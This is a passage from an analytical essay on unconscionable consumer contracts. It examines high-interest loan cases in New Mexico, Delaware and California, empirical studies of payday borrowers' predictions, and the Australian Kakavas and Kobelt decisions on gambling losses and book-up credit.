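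Testimony could usually show which of the remaining explanations was right. A judge could ask whether the buyers had looked at other freezers, whether another store had refused them credit, and how they reacted when they learned the ordinary price. If they would have gone elsewhere had they known that price, they were mistaken, and telling them in time would have protected them. If every cheaper store had already turned them away, the ordinary price of $300 would not have surprised them, and a ruling that stopped anyone from charging more might have left them without a freezer.

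## State ex rel. King v. B&B Investment Group (2014), where a court heard evidence about borrowers' reasoning

New Mexico's attorney general sued two companies that lent small sums at annual rates above 1,000 percent. At the trial in 2010, he presented testimony from borrowers, store employees, and a professor who described the mistakes such borrowers tend to make. The judge therefore had evidence about why people took the loans, while the judges in the freezer cases had to guess why anyone would pay three times the usual price. The judge found the companies' methods unconscionable but not their prices, and the state supreme court later found both unconscionable.

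### What Henrietta Charley's loan cost

The two companies, B&B Investment Group and American Cash Loans, offered "signature loans" of $50 to $300. Borrowers needed a job, an address and references, but no collateral, and repaid the loan in installments every two weeks for a year. *State of New Mexico ex rel. King v. B&B Investment Group, Inc* (Chávez, 2014), the supreme court's opinion, reports that the companies came from Illinois because New Mexico had no limit on interest rates. They began with payday loans, which fall due within a few weeks, and switched to signature loans shortly before a 2007 law capped payday loan rates at about 400 percent a year.

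Henrietta Charley, a medical assistant with three children, took home about $615 every two weeks. Her monthly bills came to more than $1,000 before food and gas, and her former husband paid child support only now and then. She borrowed $200 for groceries and gas at an annual rate of 1,147.14 percent.

That rate works out at 3.14 percent a day, or $88 every two weeks on a debt of $200. Her installment was $90.68, only $2.68 more than the interest. The trial decision, the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *State of New Mexico ex rel. King v. B&B Investment Group, Inc* (2010), lists 25 regular installments and a last one of $93.04, for a total of $2,360.04. She repaid none of the $200 until the seventeenth payment, which reduced it by $1.56. The figures fit a first payment due after three weeks, when she owed $132 in interest, with the extra $2.68 from later payments going first toward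 the unpaid interest.

| Installments paid | Total paid | Principal still owed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | $1,450.88 | $200.00 |
| 17 | $1,541.56 | $198.44 |
| 20 | $1,813.60 | about $183 |
| 23 | $2,085.64 | about $138 |
| 25 | $2,267.00 | about $65 |
| 26 | $2,360.04 | $0 |

The debt shrinks slowly at first and then quickly, because each dollar of principal that Charley repaid would save her 44 cents of interest two weeks later, which could then go toward the principal too. Borrowers could repay early and avoid the remaining interest. If Charley had been able to pay $110 each time, $19.32 more than the schedule required, she would have finished with a smaller seventh payment and paid about $710 in total, saving about $1,650. The schedule contained the information she needed to see this, but nobody at the store gave her a copy.

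### How the stores described the price

The companies' store manual told employees to print the repayment schedule for the file but "NEVER GIVE ONE TO A CUSTOMER!" The instruction appeared again in the 2010 edition, and the trial judge did not believe the companies' president, James Bartlett, when he called it a misprint.

The manual also told employees to quote interest of $1.00 to $1.50 a day for each $100 borrowed, less than half the true figure of $3.14. Advertisements promised 50 percent off, but the discount applied only to the interest in the first installment. Employees made "courtesy calls" to offer existing customers more money, and one described calling people who had a single payment left. Borrowers remembered the signing as hurried, taking about ten minutes.

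Rose Atcitty, who taught fourth grade in Navajo and English, knew the size of her payments and when they began, but not that the loan would last a year. She had chosen the lender partly because she believed that borrowing there would improve her credit record, but the companies did not report successful repayments to the credit agencies. Her mistake is easy to identify without judging how she ought to spend her money, because she was wrong about what the loan would do for her.

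### The professor's four biases

The attorney general's expert, Christopher Peterson, a law professor at the University of Utah, went beyond such misunderstandings. He testified that borrowers as a group make predictable errors of judgment, of which he described four kinds:

- Unrealistic optimism leads them to overestimate how soon they will be able to repay.
- A bias toward the present makes quick cash loom larger than later costs.
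- Framing and anchoring fix the first price they hear in their minds, so that a borrower who hears "$1.50 a day" has trouble adjusting when she sees the real cost.
- Information overload makes them give up on a complicated contract and attend to one number they understand, usually the installment.

Borrowers' testimony fitted this account. Charley and another borrower, Oscar Wellito, both expected to pay off their loans early, and several borrowers said they thought about the installment and not the total. Peterson also relied on law professor Nathalie Martin's survey of 109 users of high-cost loans in New Mexico. Three-quarters of them either could not identify their annual rate or put it between 1 and 100 percent.

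The survey shows that borrowers didn't know the annual rate, but a borrower can know what a loan costs in dollars without knowing the rate. Someone who borrows $200, knows she will owe $288 in two weeks and pays it has understood her loan, even if she couldn't convert the $88 into 1,147 percent a year. Whether a borrower will actually repay in two weeks matters more than whether she knows the annual rate.

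The testimony about particular borrowers also has a weakness. Expecting a loan to be easy to repay may reflect optimism bias, but a reasonable person would expect the same after hearing a false price and seeing no schedule. Charley may have reasoned sensibly from what the store told her. The supreme court also described the psychology loosely. It treated unrealistic optimism as another name for "fundamental attribution error", which means explaining other people's behavior by their character and overlooking their circumstances.

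Both courts also relied on federal survey data showing that people who had no bank account, or made little use of one, had less schooling and lower incomes than other New Mexicans and more often belonged to ethnic minorities. Lack of schooling has some bearing on whether a person can follow a loan contract, but ethnicity does not. A court that infers that people chose badly from the group they belong to comes close to the stereotyping that Farr found in readings of the Williams case.

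Judge Sarah Singleton, who heard the trial, accepted that borrowers were too optimistic and too focused on the present, but held that this alone did not make the loans unconscionable. The lenders also had to have exploited these traits, and she found that they had, based on the daily price, the missing schedules and the telephone calls. This limit is sensible because most people are sometimes too optimistic, and if a bias were enough by itself, hardly any contract would be safe from challenge.

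### Two views of what the loan was worth

Singleton ruled for the companies on the terms themselves. She found the rates shocking, but borrowers could avoid much of the interest by repaying early, and they received something the attorney general had ignored, "the ability to buy groceries" at once or gas to get to a new job. She thought the legislature should decide when to take a choice away from a class of consumers because they were making it badly. The legislature had abolished its limit on interest rates in 1981, and two bills on installment loans had failed in 2009. She was willing to consider whether an individual loan was worth its price, but the attorney general had not asked her to do that for most of the borrowers.

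The state's unfair-practices statute prohibits loans that produce a gross disparity between the value a person receives and the price paid. Chávez held that this value has to be objective. If it depended on need, he argued, the same loan might be illegal for a gambler but legal for a mother with hungry children, and lenders could exploit poorer people more freely. He therefore judged the loans by their terms. Besides the interest, borrowers faced late fees and a clause that made the whole year's debt, including interest, due at once if they fell behind. Unlike a mortgage, the loan left them with no asset.

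Chávez is right that desperation cannot justify every price. But he also held that the borrower's use of the money is irrelevant to the loan's value, which leaves out what would have happened without the loan. If Charley's alternative was a week without enough food, paying $88 to borrow $200 for two weeks might have been a sound decision, but paying $2,160 to borrow it for a year almost certainly was not. Whether she was choosing the first or the second depends on how long she could reasonably expect to stay in debt.

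The companies complained that the state had not shown whether each borrower thought the loan had harmed her. Chávez replied that the statute did not require individual proof and that the court could presume harm from the lenders' practices. This makes sense for a law meant to stop a business practice, since a state could not interview every customer. The court therefore did not find that every borrower had made a mistake.

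For the common-law half of the case, the court looked to public policy. Chávez wrote that the repeal of the old limit did not show that the legislature approved of every rate, because other statutes still protected borrowers. One of these was the 2007 cap on payday loans, which the companies had designed their product to avoid. He held that rates of 1,147 to 1,500 percent violated that policy as a matter of law. Peterson had testified that the loans were among the most expensive in recorded history, and the opinion compares them with the 250 percent that New York's Mafia lenders once charged. The companies' expert, economist Thomas Lehman, said that even 11,000,000 percent would be acceptable under New Mexico's statutes.

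New Mexico is one of the states where either procedural or substantive unconscionability can be enough on its own, so the two holdings rest on different grounds. The procedural holding depends on what the stores told borrowers and concealed from them. The substantive holding, on price, would apply equally to an accountant who read and understood the schedule and borrowed $100 anyway.

### A refund of everything above 15 percent

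Singleton had ordered changes to the companies' methods, and the supreme court upheld them. The stores had to hand out repayment schedules and stop quoting daily prices. They also had to wait until a borrower's file had been inactive for sixty days before urging her to borrow more. The first two orders address misunderstanding, while the sixty-day rule also helps people who understand the offer but find it hard to refuse.

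The trial judge had refused to order refunds, partly because borrowers had received something of value. The supreme court reversed that ruling, struck the interest rate from every contract, and applied a statute that supplies a rate of up to 15 percent when a contract names none. Wellito had borrowed $100 and paid $160.64. He now owed $115 in total, so the companies had to return $45.64. Under the same formula, Charley would owe $230 in total, and her payments would have exceeded that with her third installment. Vigil records in *Your Credit, Inc. v. Kathleen MacGregor* that New Mexico's Court of Appeals later applied the formula to another lender's customer.

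The remedy is simple, but it does not recreate a bargain that Charley could have made. A store would be very unlikely to lend $200 to someone in her position for $30 a year, which would have to cover wages, rent and losses from customers who never repaid. The court was deciding how much of the money the companies could keep, so it did not need to find a price that would keep them lending. The legislature later capped rates on future loans at 175 percent from 2018 and 36 percent from 2023.

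### What Gloria James thought she was borrowing

A Delaware case two years later, *James v. National Financial, LLC* (Laster, 2016), gives much more detail about one borrower. Gloria James cleaned rooms at the Hotel DuPont in Wilmington and took home about $1,100 a month. In May 2013 she borrowed $200 from National Financial for food and rent. The contract called for 26 interest-only payments of $60 and a final payment of $260, for a total of $1,820 at a stated rate of 838.45 percent.

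James believed that she would repay $260 in two payments of $130. The store quoted its price as "$30 on $100", a formula left over from payday loans, on which customers paid the fee once and repaid the money on their next payday. On her new loan, the fee recurred every two weeks. When customers noticed the annual rate, employees told them that it meant nothing unless they kept the loan for a year. The manager who served James typed her plan into his computer as two payments totaling $293, then printed a contract that matched neither his figure nor hers.

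In other respects she reasoned well. The manager offered her $400, and she turned down the extra money because she did not think she could repay it. She also asked the store not to take payments from her card, since she knew from experience that failed attempts could lead to fees. The day after she signed, she broke her hand at work, which nobody could have foreseen, and she then defaulted.

Laster organized his analysis around ten factors from an earlier Delaware decision, Fritz v. Nationwide Mutual Insurance (1990), and grouped them under procedural and substantive unconscionability.

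| Substantive | Procedural |
|---|---|
| Excessive price, or a price far above cost | A printed form that the stronger party offers on a take-it-or-leave-it basis |
| Denial of basic rights and remedies | The circumstances in which the parties signed |
| Penalty clauses | Exploitation of people who are poor, uneducated or unsophisticated |
| Harmful clauses hidden in fine print | Unequal bargaining or economic power |
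| Harmful clauses in confusing language | |
| Overall imbalance of rights and duties | |

A judge using a list like this has to show which facts mattered, but the list does not set the weight of each factor, and some factors overlap. Laster counted fine print and confusing language as substantive, but only in clauses that harm the signer. California's justices later insisted in Fuentes's case that illegibility is only procedural.

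Laster's decision rested mainly on the price. National's expert, the law professor Todd Zywicki, argued that a rate of 838 percent could result from competition and that a rational person might use expensive credit to avoid something worse. In one of his examples, a worker borrows to repair a car at once and so saves weeks of bus fares and lost time. Laster accepted this logic for short loans. But the worker in the example borrowed at an annual rate of 309 percent and repaid quickly, and Zywicki had not studied National's costs, its losses from default, or the Wilmington market. Laster concluded that no rational borrower would agree to pay the full charges unless she was under duress or mistaken about the facts.

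That is Lord Hardwicke's inference, and direct evidence supports it here. James did misunderstand the loan. The size of her mistake is harder to establish because she could repay early. She had repaid each of her five earlier loans from National within about two months. The fifth, also for $200, cost her $193 in interest and fees. Her record suggests she would have paid about $200 to borrow $200, far more than the $60 she expected but far less than the $1,620 in the contract.

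She believed she had repaid each of those loans in one or two payments, but four of the five had taken three to five. Experience had not corrected her view of her own borrowing, so her return to the same store is weak evidence that she was satisfied with what the earlier loans had cost.

Laster canceled the loan. He also found that National had violated the federal Truth in Lending Act by misstating the loan's annual rate, which entitled James to double the interest. The ABA Journal's *Delaware Chancery Court voids 'unconscionable' payday loan, awards borrower damages* reports an award of $3,237 plus attorney's fees, after subtracting the $3 of principal she still owed.

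### Whether a high rate can be enough

James and Charley both received misleading descriptions of their loans, but the borrowers in the California Supreme Court's *De La Torre v. CashCall, Inc.* (2018) accepted that CashCall's advertising was honest and its disclosures accurate. CashCall had lent them $2,600 for 42 months at 96 or 135 percent a year. Repaying such a loan in equal monthly installments costs about $9,100 at the lower rate and $12,400 at the higher one. California capped rates only on loans below $2,500, and a federal appeals court asked the state's justices whether the rate on a larger loan could make it unconscionable.

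The justices said it could, because an interest rate is a price and a price can be unconscionable like any other term. A borrower may object to the rate alone, but she must also show some oppression or surprise. The judge must consider why the rate is high, not just compare it with a fixed number as under a statutory cap. If a lender charges more because many of its customers default, that counts in its favor. CashCall's borrowers still had to prove that their loans were unconscionable, and Arkansas Online noted at the time that the ruling did not end their lawsuit.

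This position is narrower than New Mexico's, where the court condemned a range of rates for everyone. Cuéllar, who wrote the California opinion, admitted that some remedies for a whole class of borrowers might work much like a rate cap, and left that problem to the federal courts. He listed borrowers' "cognitive limitations" among the facts that can show unequal bargaining power, so testimony like Peterson's could matter in California too. A lender could answer it with evidence that its customers understood what they were agreeing to.

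### How well payday borrowers predict their own debts

Ronald Mann, a law professor at Columbia, tested this in *Assessing the Optimism of Payday Loan Borrowers* (2013). He surveyed more than 1,300 customers of one payday lender, in several states, as they took out loans. He asked how long they expected to stay in debt and compared their answers with the lender's records over roughly the next 200 days. About 60 percent predicted when they would be out of debt to within two weeks. Most expected to borrow again before they paid off the debt, and those who were wrong were not consistently too optimistic.

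This counts against the claim that borrowers as a group are hopelessly optimistic. But the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that regulates such loans, read Mann's data differently in its 2017 payday lending rule. It pointed out that the people who ended up with the longest runs of debt had generally not expected them, and that borrowers' predictions had no significant relationship to how long they stayed in debt. Both readings can be correct, because if most people predict a short debt and most have one, most predictions will be close even though nobody can tell in advance who will get stuck. Since those who get stuck pay the most interest, a small group's errors can account for a large part of the harm.

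Hunt Allcott, Joshua Kim, Dmitry Taubinsky and Jonathan Zinman ran a larger test in *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?* (2022). They surveyed over a thousand customers of a payday lender in Indiana, who on average put their chance of borrowing again within eight weeks at 70 percent. In the group that received no incentive to stop, 74 percent borrowed again. The researchers also surveyed 103 experts on payday lending and behavioral economics, who had expected borrowers to be far too optimistic.

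The average covers both new and experienced customers, whose accuracy differed. People who had taken three or fewer loans from the lender in the previous six months, about a quarter of the sample, underestimated their chance of borrowing again by around 20 percentage points. Everyone else was almost exactly right. Charley had never taken out a small loan before, so Peterson's theory may well have fitted her. James had used expensive loans for four or five years, but she had taken only two from National in the six months before her disputed loan, so she would have counted as inexperienced by this measure.

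Neither study settles the New Mexico case. Both lenders cooperated with the researchers and may not be typical. Their customers had ordinary payday loans, which commonly cost $15 per $100 borrowed, and they faced that charge again every couple of weeks. Signature loan borrowers had less chance to learn, because a year of installments looked alike and the stores hid the schedule that would have explained them. Still, the studies make it hard to presume that someone who keeps returning to a payday lender did not expect to. A judge who hears expert evidence about borrowers in general should at least ask whether the person in court is new to this kind of loan.

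### Borrowers who see the cost coming

An accurate prediction does not prove that a choice was sound. People with *present bias* give extra weight to whatever happens now, so they can abandon a plan when the time comes, even if they knew beforehand that they would.

Suppose a woman owes $230 on payday for a $200 loan. She can pay it all, or pay a $30 fee and owe $230 again two weeks later. Looking ahead, she compares $230 with $260 and plans to pay in full. But on payday she counts future costs at 80 percent of their size, so paying now costs her $230 while delaying seems to cost $214 ($30 plus 80 percent of $230). She delays, and two weeks later the same reasoning leads her to delay again. She will expect to repay on time if she is unaware of this habit, but if she knows herself, she will foresee the delay and still wish she could prevent it.

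Allcott and his colleagues tested for this wish. They offered some borrowers a reward of $100 for staying out of payday debt for eight weeks and measured how much guaranteed money people would give up for the offer. Someone who thinks she has a 40 percent chance of earning the $100, and who trusts her future decisions, should value the offer at no more than about $40. Borrowers on average valued it more highly than this calculation would justify, which suggests they wanted help keeping to their plans.

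Of the orders in the New Mexico case, the ban on calls offering more money would help such a borrower more than the repayment schedule, because the ban removes a temptation while the schedule would only repeat what she already knows. In the researchers' model, banning payday loans leaves borrowers worse off, but limiting repeat loans might benefit them by making them repay sooner. That result depends on the normative assumption that the plan a borrower makes in advance represents her interests better than what she does on payday. The assumption is plausible, particularly when she asks for help keeping to the plan, but no one could infer it from her borrowing record.

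Other borrowers correctly predict how often they will renew and wish only that they had more money. A woman whose wages do not cover the rent may expect to renew her loan four times because she has worked out that she will be short on each of the next four paydays. She has made no error, and her loan record would look the same as that of the woman who keeps abandoning her plan.

In an experiment reported in Marianne Bertrand and Adair Morse's *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases, and Payday Borrowing* (2011), a payday chain showed customers how the fees on a loan add up in dollars over several months. Their borrowing over the next four months fell by about 11 percent, so some had evidently been underestimating the cost. Most of the borrowing continued, perhaps because customers lacked a cheaper choice, or because they knew the cost and gave in to temptation.

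Singleton thought the borrowers had few other places to go, and treated this as a reason to find the process unconscionable. But borrowers with few alternatives may also be worse off when a lender leaves. The California justices cited research by Neil Bhutta and colleagues, who found that many consumers turned to other high-interest credit after states restricted payday loans. Whether Charley would have been better off without the signature loan depends on what her alternative was. She would have been much better off with a payday loan, which under New Mexico's 2007 cap would have cost her $31.50 for two weeks instead of $88. But it required a personal check or permission to debit an account, and the number of payday lenders had fallen sharply since the cap. If her only other choice was to leave a bill unpaid, the answer depends on the late fee and on how soon she could really have repaid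 the $200.

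## Kakavas v. Crown (2013) and ASIC v. Kobelt (2019), where the court accepted the choice as the customer's own

Harry Kakavas, an Australian real estate salesman, made conflicting choices about gambling, as a payday borrower does when she plans to repay her loan and then renews it, but he did so over a much longer period. Over the years he banned himself from three casinos, and in 2005 and 2006 he lost A$20.5 million at one of them. In 2013 the High Court of Australia, the country's highest court, held that he had to bear the loss. In 2019 it divided four to three over a storekeeper who held his Aboriginal customers' bank cards and, with their permission, emptied their accounts on payday. Both decisions drew on a principle under which courts consider how well the weaker party could judge their own interests and what the stronger party knew and did. The principle does not require harsh terms.

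### The guarantee in Amadio

The principle takes its modern form from Commercial Bank of Australia v. Amadio (1983). Giovanni and Cesira Amadio were Italian immigrants in their seventies with limited English. To help their son's building company, they gave its bank a guarantee and a mortgage over a building they owned. They believed they were risking at most A$50,000 for six months, but the guarantee had no limit on amount or time. The bank knew the company was in serious trouble and had helped it look solvent by choosing which of its checks to pay. When the company failed, the bank demanded about A$240,000. The High Court set the whole transaction aside.

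In *Kakavas v Crown Melbourne Limited* (2013), the High Court of Australia quoted Justice Mason's statement of the principle. One party must have a *special disadvantage*, a condition or circumstance that seriously affects their ability to judge their own best interests. The other party must know of it, or have reason to know, and take unfair advantage. In Justice Deane's version, the stronger party must then prove that the transaction was "fair, just and reasonable". The fairness of the terms therefore matters mainly as a defense, and a plaintiff can win without showing that the terms were grossly one-sided.

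Many things can be a special disadvantage. The list in Blomley v. Ryan (1956) includes poverty, sickness, age, drunkenness, illiteracy and the lack of a necessary explanation, so it covers misunderstanding, faulty reasoning and lack of options. In Louth v. Diprose (1992), the disadvantage was infatuation. A solicitor who fully understood the transaction bought a house for a woman who did not return his feelings, after she had manufactured a crisis about losing her home.

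Even a badly impaired choice does not by itself establish unconscionable dealing. Deane wrote in Louth that courts intervene "not merely to relieve the plaintiff from the consequences of his own foolishness" but to prevent his victimization. He had already distinguished unconscionable dealing, which concerns the stronger party's behavior in obtaining or keeping the benefit, from undue influence, which concerns the quality of the weaker party's consent.

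### A gambler who bargained with the casino

Kakavas began gambling at Crown's Melbourne casino in 1994, when he was 27. That year he lost A$110,000 of his father's money and defrauded a finance company of about A$286,000. He banned himself from the casino in November 1995, while the criminal case was pending. In 1996 the psychologist Bernard Healey diagnosed him as a "classic pathological gambler".

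In 1998 Kakavas served four months in prison and then asked Crown to lift the ban. Crown agreed, but imposed its own ban because he faced armed robbery charges. He spent the next three years asking to return and sometimes threatening to sue. Meanwhile he moved to the Gold Coast in Queensland, where he banned himself from the local casino in 2000. By April 2001 he had done the same at Burswood, a casino in Perth.

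Crown became interested in him again in 2004, when it learned that he was prospering and losing large sums in Las Vegas. It offered to readmit him if a psychologist or psychiatrist reported that he no longer had a gambling problem. Healey refused to write the report. A senior Crown officer urged Kakavas to "try any psychologist", and he found one who wrote that she could not assess his suitability for readmission. She also passed on his assurance that he had conquered his past demons and would ban himself again if he relapsed, and Crown let him back in.

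Kakavas bargained hard before he returned to Crown, asking for the use of its private jet, accommodation, rebates and particular betting limits. In March 2005 he spent a night at Crown's hotel without gambling because Crown would not agree to the limit he wanted on each hand. Once he started playing, under one of their agreements Crown paid him a commission of 0.65 percent of everything he bet. The casino's mathematical advantage on the main bets in baccarat, his game, is a little over 1 percent, so he had persuaded Crown to give back roughly half of it.

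Kakavas gambled at Crown's casino on 28 occasions between June 2005 and August 2006. Nine months in, he was A$2.69 million ahead. By the end he had bet A$1.479 billion and lost A$20.5 million, or about 1.4 percent of what he staked. That is close to what any player should expect to lose on so many bets, so the size of the loss reflects how much he gambled and is not evidence that he played badly. Crown had offered him odds at least as good as anyone else's.

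### Why the High Court held him to his bets

At trial Kakavas argued that Crown had lured a known problem gambler with gifts. When that failed, he told the High Court that Crown had exploited his inability to make sensible decisions once he was at the table. The judges replied that this overlooked his decisions to fly to Melbourne, which he made many times over many weeks, when he was not gambling and could think calmly. He had also stayed away from October 2005 to March 2006, and he often stopped playing with money still in his account.

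The experts agreed that Kakavas met the criteria for pathological gambling but disagreed about how much control he had left. Alex Blaszczynski, a psychologist called by Kakavas, said that inducements like Crown's would make his urge to resume gambling "virtually impossible to resist". Clive Allcock, a psychiatrist called by Crown, thought that people with the condition find it harder to stop but are still choosing not to. The trial judge said he accepted the expert evidence but did not mention this disagreement. The High Court inferred that he preferred Allcock's view, because he had expressly rejected the claim that the urge was nearly impossible to resist. The judges added that a diagnosis does not in itself show that someone could not control his behavior at a particular time.

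The judges also held that Crown did not know of any such incapacity. Kakavas presented himself as a rich businessman who had overcome his troubles, and wealthy gamblers can show many signs of the disorder without having it. The judges wrote that relief requires "proof of a predatory state of mind", and that indifference to the other side's interests is not enough. But deliberately ignoring the obvious counts as knowledge. They contrasted Kakavas with a widowed pensioner whom a casino invites to cash her pension check and gamble with the proceeds.

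Ludmilla Robinson objects in *The Conscience of the King* that the decision effectively limits the relief equity offers for unconscionable behavior. Practical Ethics, an Oxford University blog, stresses instead that the outcome depended on findings of fact. Both have a point. A different finding about Kakavas's self-control would have removed one ground for the decision, but he would still have lost because the court required a predatory state of mind. That requirement also applies to plaintiffs whose impairment is much clearer than his.

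One part of the case shows how much a claim of unconscionability depends on what the other side knew. The New South Wales police commissioner had banned Kakavas from Sydney's casino in 2000. Under a law that took effect in 2004, anyone subject to such a ban forfeited any winnings at a Victorian casino to the state. Kakavas said he would never have played at Crown had he known this, which is easy to believe, since he could lose money there but had no right to keep his winnings. But Crown's staff had not realized this either, and had paid him when he won. The judges held that the ban was a legal restriction, not a personal disability, and that he was responsible for finding out its effect. Although he was mistaken about something as basic as whether he could keep his winnings, he had no claim because Crown had made the same mistake.

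### His bets against his self-exclusion orders

The self-exclusion orders can be read as showing what Kakavas really wanted, and the bets as lapses. Someone who bans himself from a casino usually does so when he isn't gambling, and the only obvious reason to give up a pleasure he can foresee is that he expects to choose badly later. Blaszczynski read the orders this way, as attempts to reduce gambling that Kakavas saw as out of control.

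The details make this less convincing. Kakavas signed the first order while he was awaiting sentencing for fraud, and he told the court that he had stolen to support an addiction. Crown thought he claimed the addiction to win sympathy. Kakavas then spent years trying to get back in while Crown refused to admit him, and those efforts were as deliberate as his signing of the order.

The Gold Coast order is better evidence. Kakavas was not awaiting sentence when he signed it, and in July 2002, about two years later, he told a Crown employee that it was still in force. Leaving a ban in place for two years is stronger evidence than signing one. Allcock observed that gamblers usually contemplate stopping after a losing session, and an order signed then may also reflect a passing mood. But Kakavas was still asking Crown to readmit him after he had banned himself on the Gold Coast. He may have wanted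 to avoid gambling near home but gamble heavily on trips. If so, his choices were consistent, and the local ban did not show a wish to give up gambling altogether.

The High Court's point about the trips is a good answer to the claim that excitement at the table explains everything, but a weaker answer to Blaszczynski's other claim, that Kakavas overestimated his abilities and believed he could do better than other players. That belief could influence his decisions even when he was calm and at home. His skill as a negotiator doesn't rule it out, because he could negotiate very well for a private jet and still misjudge his chances of winning. One of the appeal judges noted that Kakavas knew the house had an edge, but many gamblers know this and still expect to beat it.

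So a value learner could not settle the matter by giving more weight to calm choices than to excited ones. That rule is a reasonable normative assumption, and it would discount the individual bets. But the calmer choices also conflict, because the self-exclusion orders are evidence against a wish to gamble, while the campaign to return, the negotiations and the flights are evidence for it. On balance the evidence suggests that by 2005 Kakavas wanted to gamble for high stakes. It does not show whether he would still have wanted to if he had accepted that he would probably lose.

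The psychologist's report was a chance to have an independent person ask Kakavas, before he placed a bet, what he expected from the casino and why he had banned himself from others. The High Court described Crown's caution as "self-protective prudence", which may be right about its motive. But because Crown treated the report as a formality, its belief in his recovery rested largely on what he had told a psychologist who said she could not assess him.

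His later behavior does not resolve the doubt. After August 2006 he repeatedly asked Crown to let him gamble, and Crown refused. He lost money in Las Vegas, the Bahamas and New Zealand before November, and said at the trial that he had not gambled since. By then he was suing for the return of his losses, so he had an obvious reason to say he had not really chosen to gamble.

### Bank cards at a remote store

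The High Court of Australia's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Kobelt* (2019) concerned a general store called Nobbys, which Lindsay Kobelt ran in Mintabie, a settlement about 1,100 kilometers from Adelaide. Almost all his customers were Anangu, the Aboriginal people of the surrounding lands, and most were poor and had little schooling. He sold them food, fuel and second-hand cars on credit under a system called "book-up".

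A customer who wanted credit gave Kobelt her debit card and its PIN, and he usually kept the card until she had repaid him. On the morning her wages or welfare payment arrived, he or a relative withdrew all or nearly all of it, too early for her to have any practical chance of moving the money by telephone or internet. He could not see how much was in the account, so he tried different amounts until a withdrawal went through. At least half of the money went toward her debt. She could spend the rest, but, as the Parliament of Australia's *Unconscionability and a 'Hobsons choice'* explains, she had to return to the store for goods or cash, or pay a fee for a "purchase order" to use at another store.

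Kobelt gave most of this credit to people buying his second-hand cars, according to a barristers' note, CommBar Matters' *No answer*. The law firm Macpherson Kelley reports that these sales carried a high credit charge. As with the Washington furniture stores, a high charge may partly reflect the cost of lending to people who might not repay. Customers could stop Kobelt's withdrawals by canceling the card or having their pay sent to another account. Go To Court, a legal information site, reports that some canceled their cards and that he usually did not pursue their debts. But a lender who can reach the borrower's pay before she does has excellent security as long as the card works, which should make the loan cheaper.

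The evidence before the courts showed that customers understood the basic elements of book-up, authorized the withdrawals and generally supported both the system and Kobelt's business. One reason was that Anangu custom obliges people to share what they have with certain relatives who ask for it, a practice anthropologists call demand sharing, and relatives could not ask for money that was already at the store. Another was that book-up let a family buy food late in the pay period, when it might otherwise have spent everything.

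Kobelt's records were inadequate and often illegible, so a customer could understand how book-up worked but have no reliable way to check how much she still owed on her car. General approval of the system is weak evidence that she would have approved of the price.

### How the judges divided

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the country's financial regulator, sued Kobelt under a statute that forbids "unconscionable" conduct in financial services. The statute does not define the word and goes further than the older judge-made principle. Under it, a court may condemn a whole system of conduct without identifying anyone it harmed. The court may consider, among other things, the parties' bargaining strength, the customer's understanding, and whether the supplier imposed conditions that were not reasonably necessary to protect its legitimate interests. ASIC initially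 brought claims about four named customers but dropped them and challenged only the system, as it applied to 117 people.

Justice White, the trial judge, ruled for ASIC and imposed a penalty of A$100,000. He found that Kobelt had taken advantage of his customers' poverty and lack of financial literacy to tie them to his store. He said their freedom to run their own lives deserved respect, but their disadvantages reduced the weight he could give to their agreement. Three appeal judges reversed him on this issue. They emphasized that customers understood the basics, joined voluntarily and knew how to get out, and that Kobelt had not been dishonest or put undue pressure on them. Justice Wigney added that White had paid too little attention to anthropological evidence about why people chose book-up, and that he thought Kobelt was meeting a demand.

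The High Court upheld the reversal. Chief Justice Kiefel and Justice Bell found it decisive that Kobelt had gained no "unconscientious advantage" from his customers' weakness. Justice Keane agreed, concluding in a passage quoted in a statement by ASIC that the regulator had failed to show that Kobelt used his customers' vulnerability "in order to extract financial advantage from them". According to Level Twenty Seven Chambers' *Moral obloquy or commercial autonomy* (2020), the majority accepted that the Anangu regarded book-up as a way of exercising "agency", meaning choice in what they saw as their own interests. Justice Gageler, the fourth member of the majority, stressed the respect due to the Anangu.

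Justices Nettle and Gordon, in a joint dissent, and Justice Edelman, in a separate one, thought the same facts showed exploitation. People who are poor, isolated and unable to borrow elsewhere may willingly agree to bad terms, but that does not excuse the lender if their situation made them willing. Mason had made a similar point in Amadio, where he accepted that a victim's decision may be independent and voluntary and still result from the disadvantage. Edelman also argued that Parliament had meant the statute to reach further than the judge-made rule.

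The disagreement over culture was partly about whose standards to apply. ASIC argued that nobody would tolerate such a system elsewhere in Australia, and that the customers' vulnerability should not excuse it. The majority thought it wrong to judge book-up by the standards of communities with different customs and services. Under ASIC's approach, a judge may assume that everyone wants an ordinary bank account and mistake an unfamiliar preference for an error. The majority's approach may lead judges to explain every hardship by culture, and so to hold lenders to lower standards when their customers are Aboriginal.

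The cultural evidence explains only some features of book-up. Demand sharing gives a customer a good reason to want someone else to hold her money, but no reason to want illegible records or expensive credit on a car. Her poverty and the lack of other lenders explain much better why she put up with those.

### What the customers' approval can show

A customer's preference for book-up depends on her alternatives. A 2002 report commissioned by ASIC found that book-up was often the only credit available to Aboriginal consumers. At least one of the other two stores in Mintabie offered book-up on similar terms. So a customer who chose it probably preferred it to having no credit, which in a place that remote might mean having no car.

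Suppose one of Kobelt's customers is paid A$600 a fortnight. Under his system, he takes all of it, puts A$300 toward her car and lets her spend the other A$300 through his store. He could instead have offered to take only A$300 by regular bank payment and leave the rest in her account. Her agreement to the first arrangement does not show whether she would have preferred the second. A judge cannot assume that she would have, because some customers wanted their money out of the reach of relatives. For them, Kobelt's taking all the money may have been the most useful feature of the system, even though it looks the worst to an outsider.

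A customer of that kind resembled a gambler who bans himself from a casino, because she gave up control of her money in advance so that neither her relatives nor her own impulse spending could use it up by the middle of the fortnight. The arrangement helped her only if it did no more than that. A casino earns nothing from a self-exclusion order, but Kobelt gained repayment and a customer who would find it hard to shop elsewhere. However, when a customer was traveling, he sometimes returned her card before she had cleared the debt, which suggests that he used the system with some flexibility.

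The customers' general satisfaction does not show whether most of them were closer to this description or simply had no alternative. A better test would have been to offer them both arrangements at the same price and see which they took. Since ASIC had given up its claims about individuals, the High Court did not have to decide whether any particular person had chosen well. The majority reasoned that Kobelt had not taken unfair advantage, which could be true even if some of the 117 had made a mistake.

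### Stubbings and Productivity Partners

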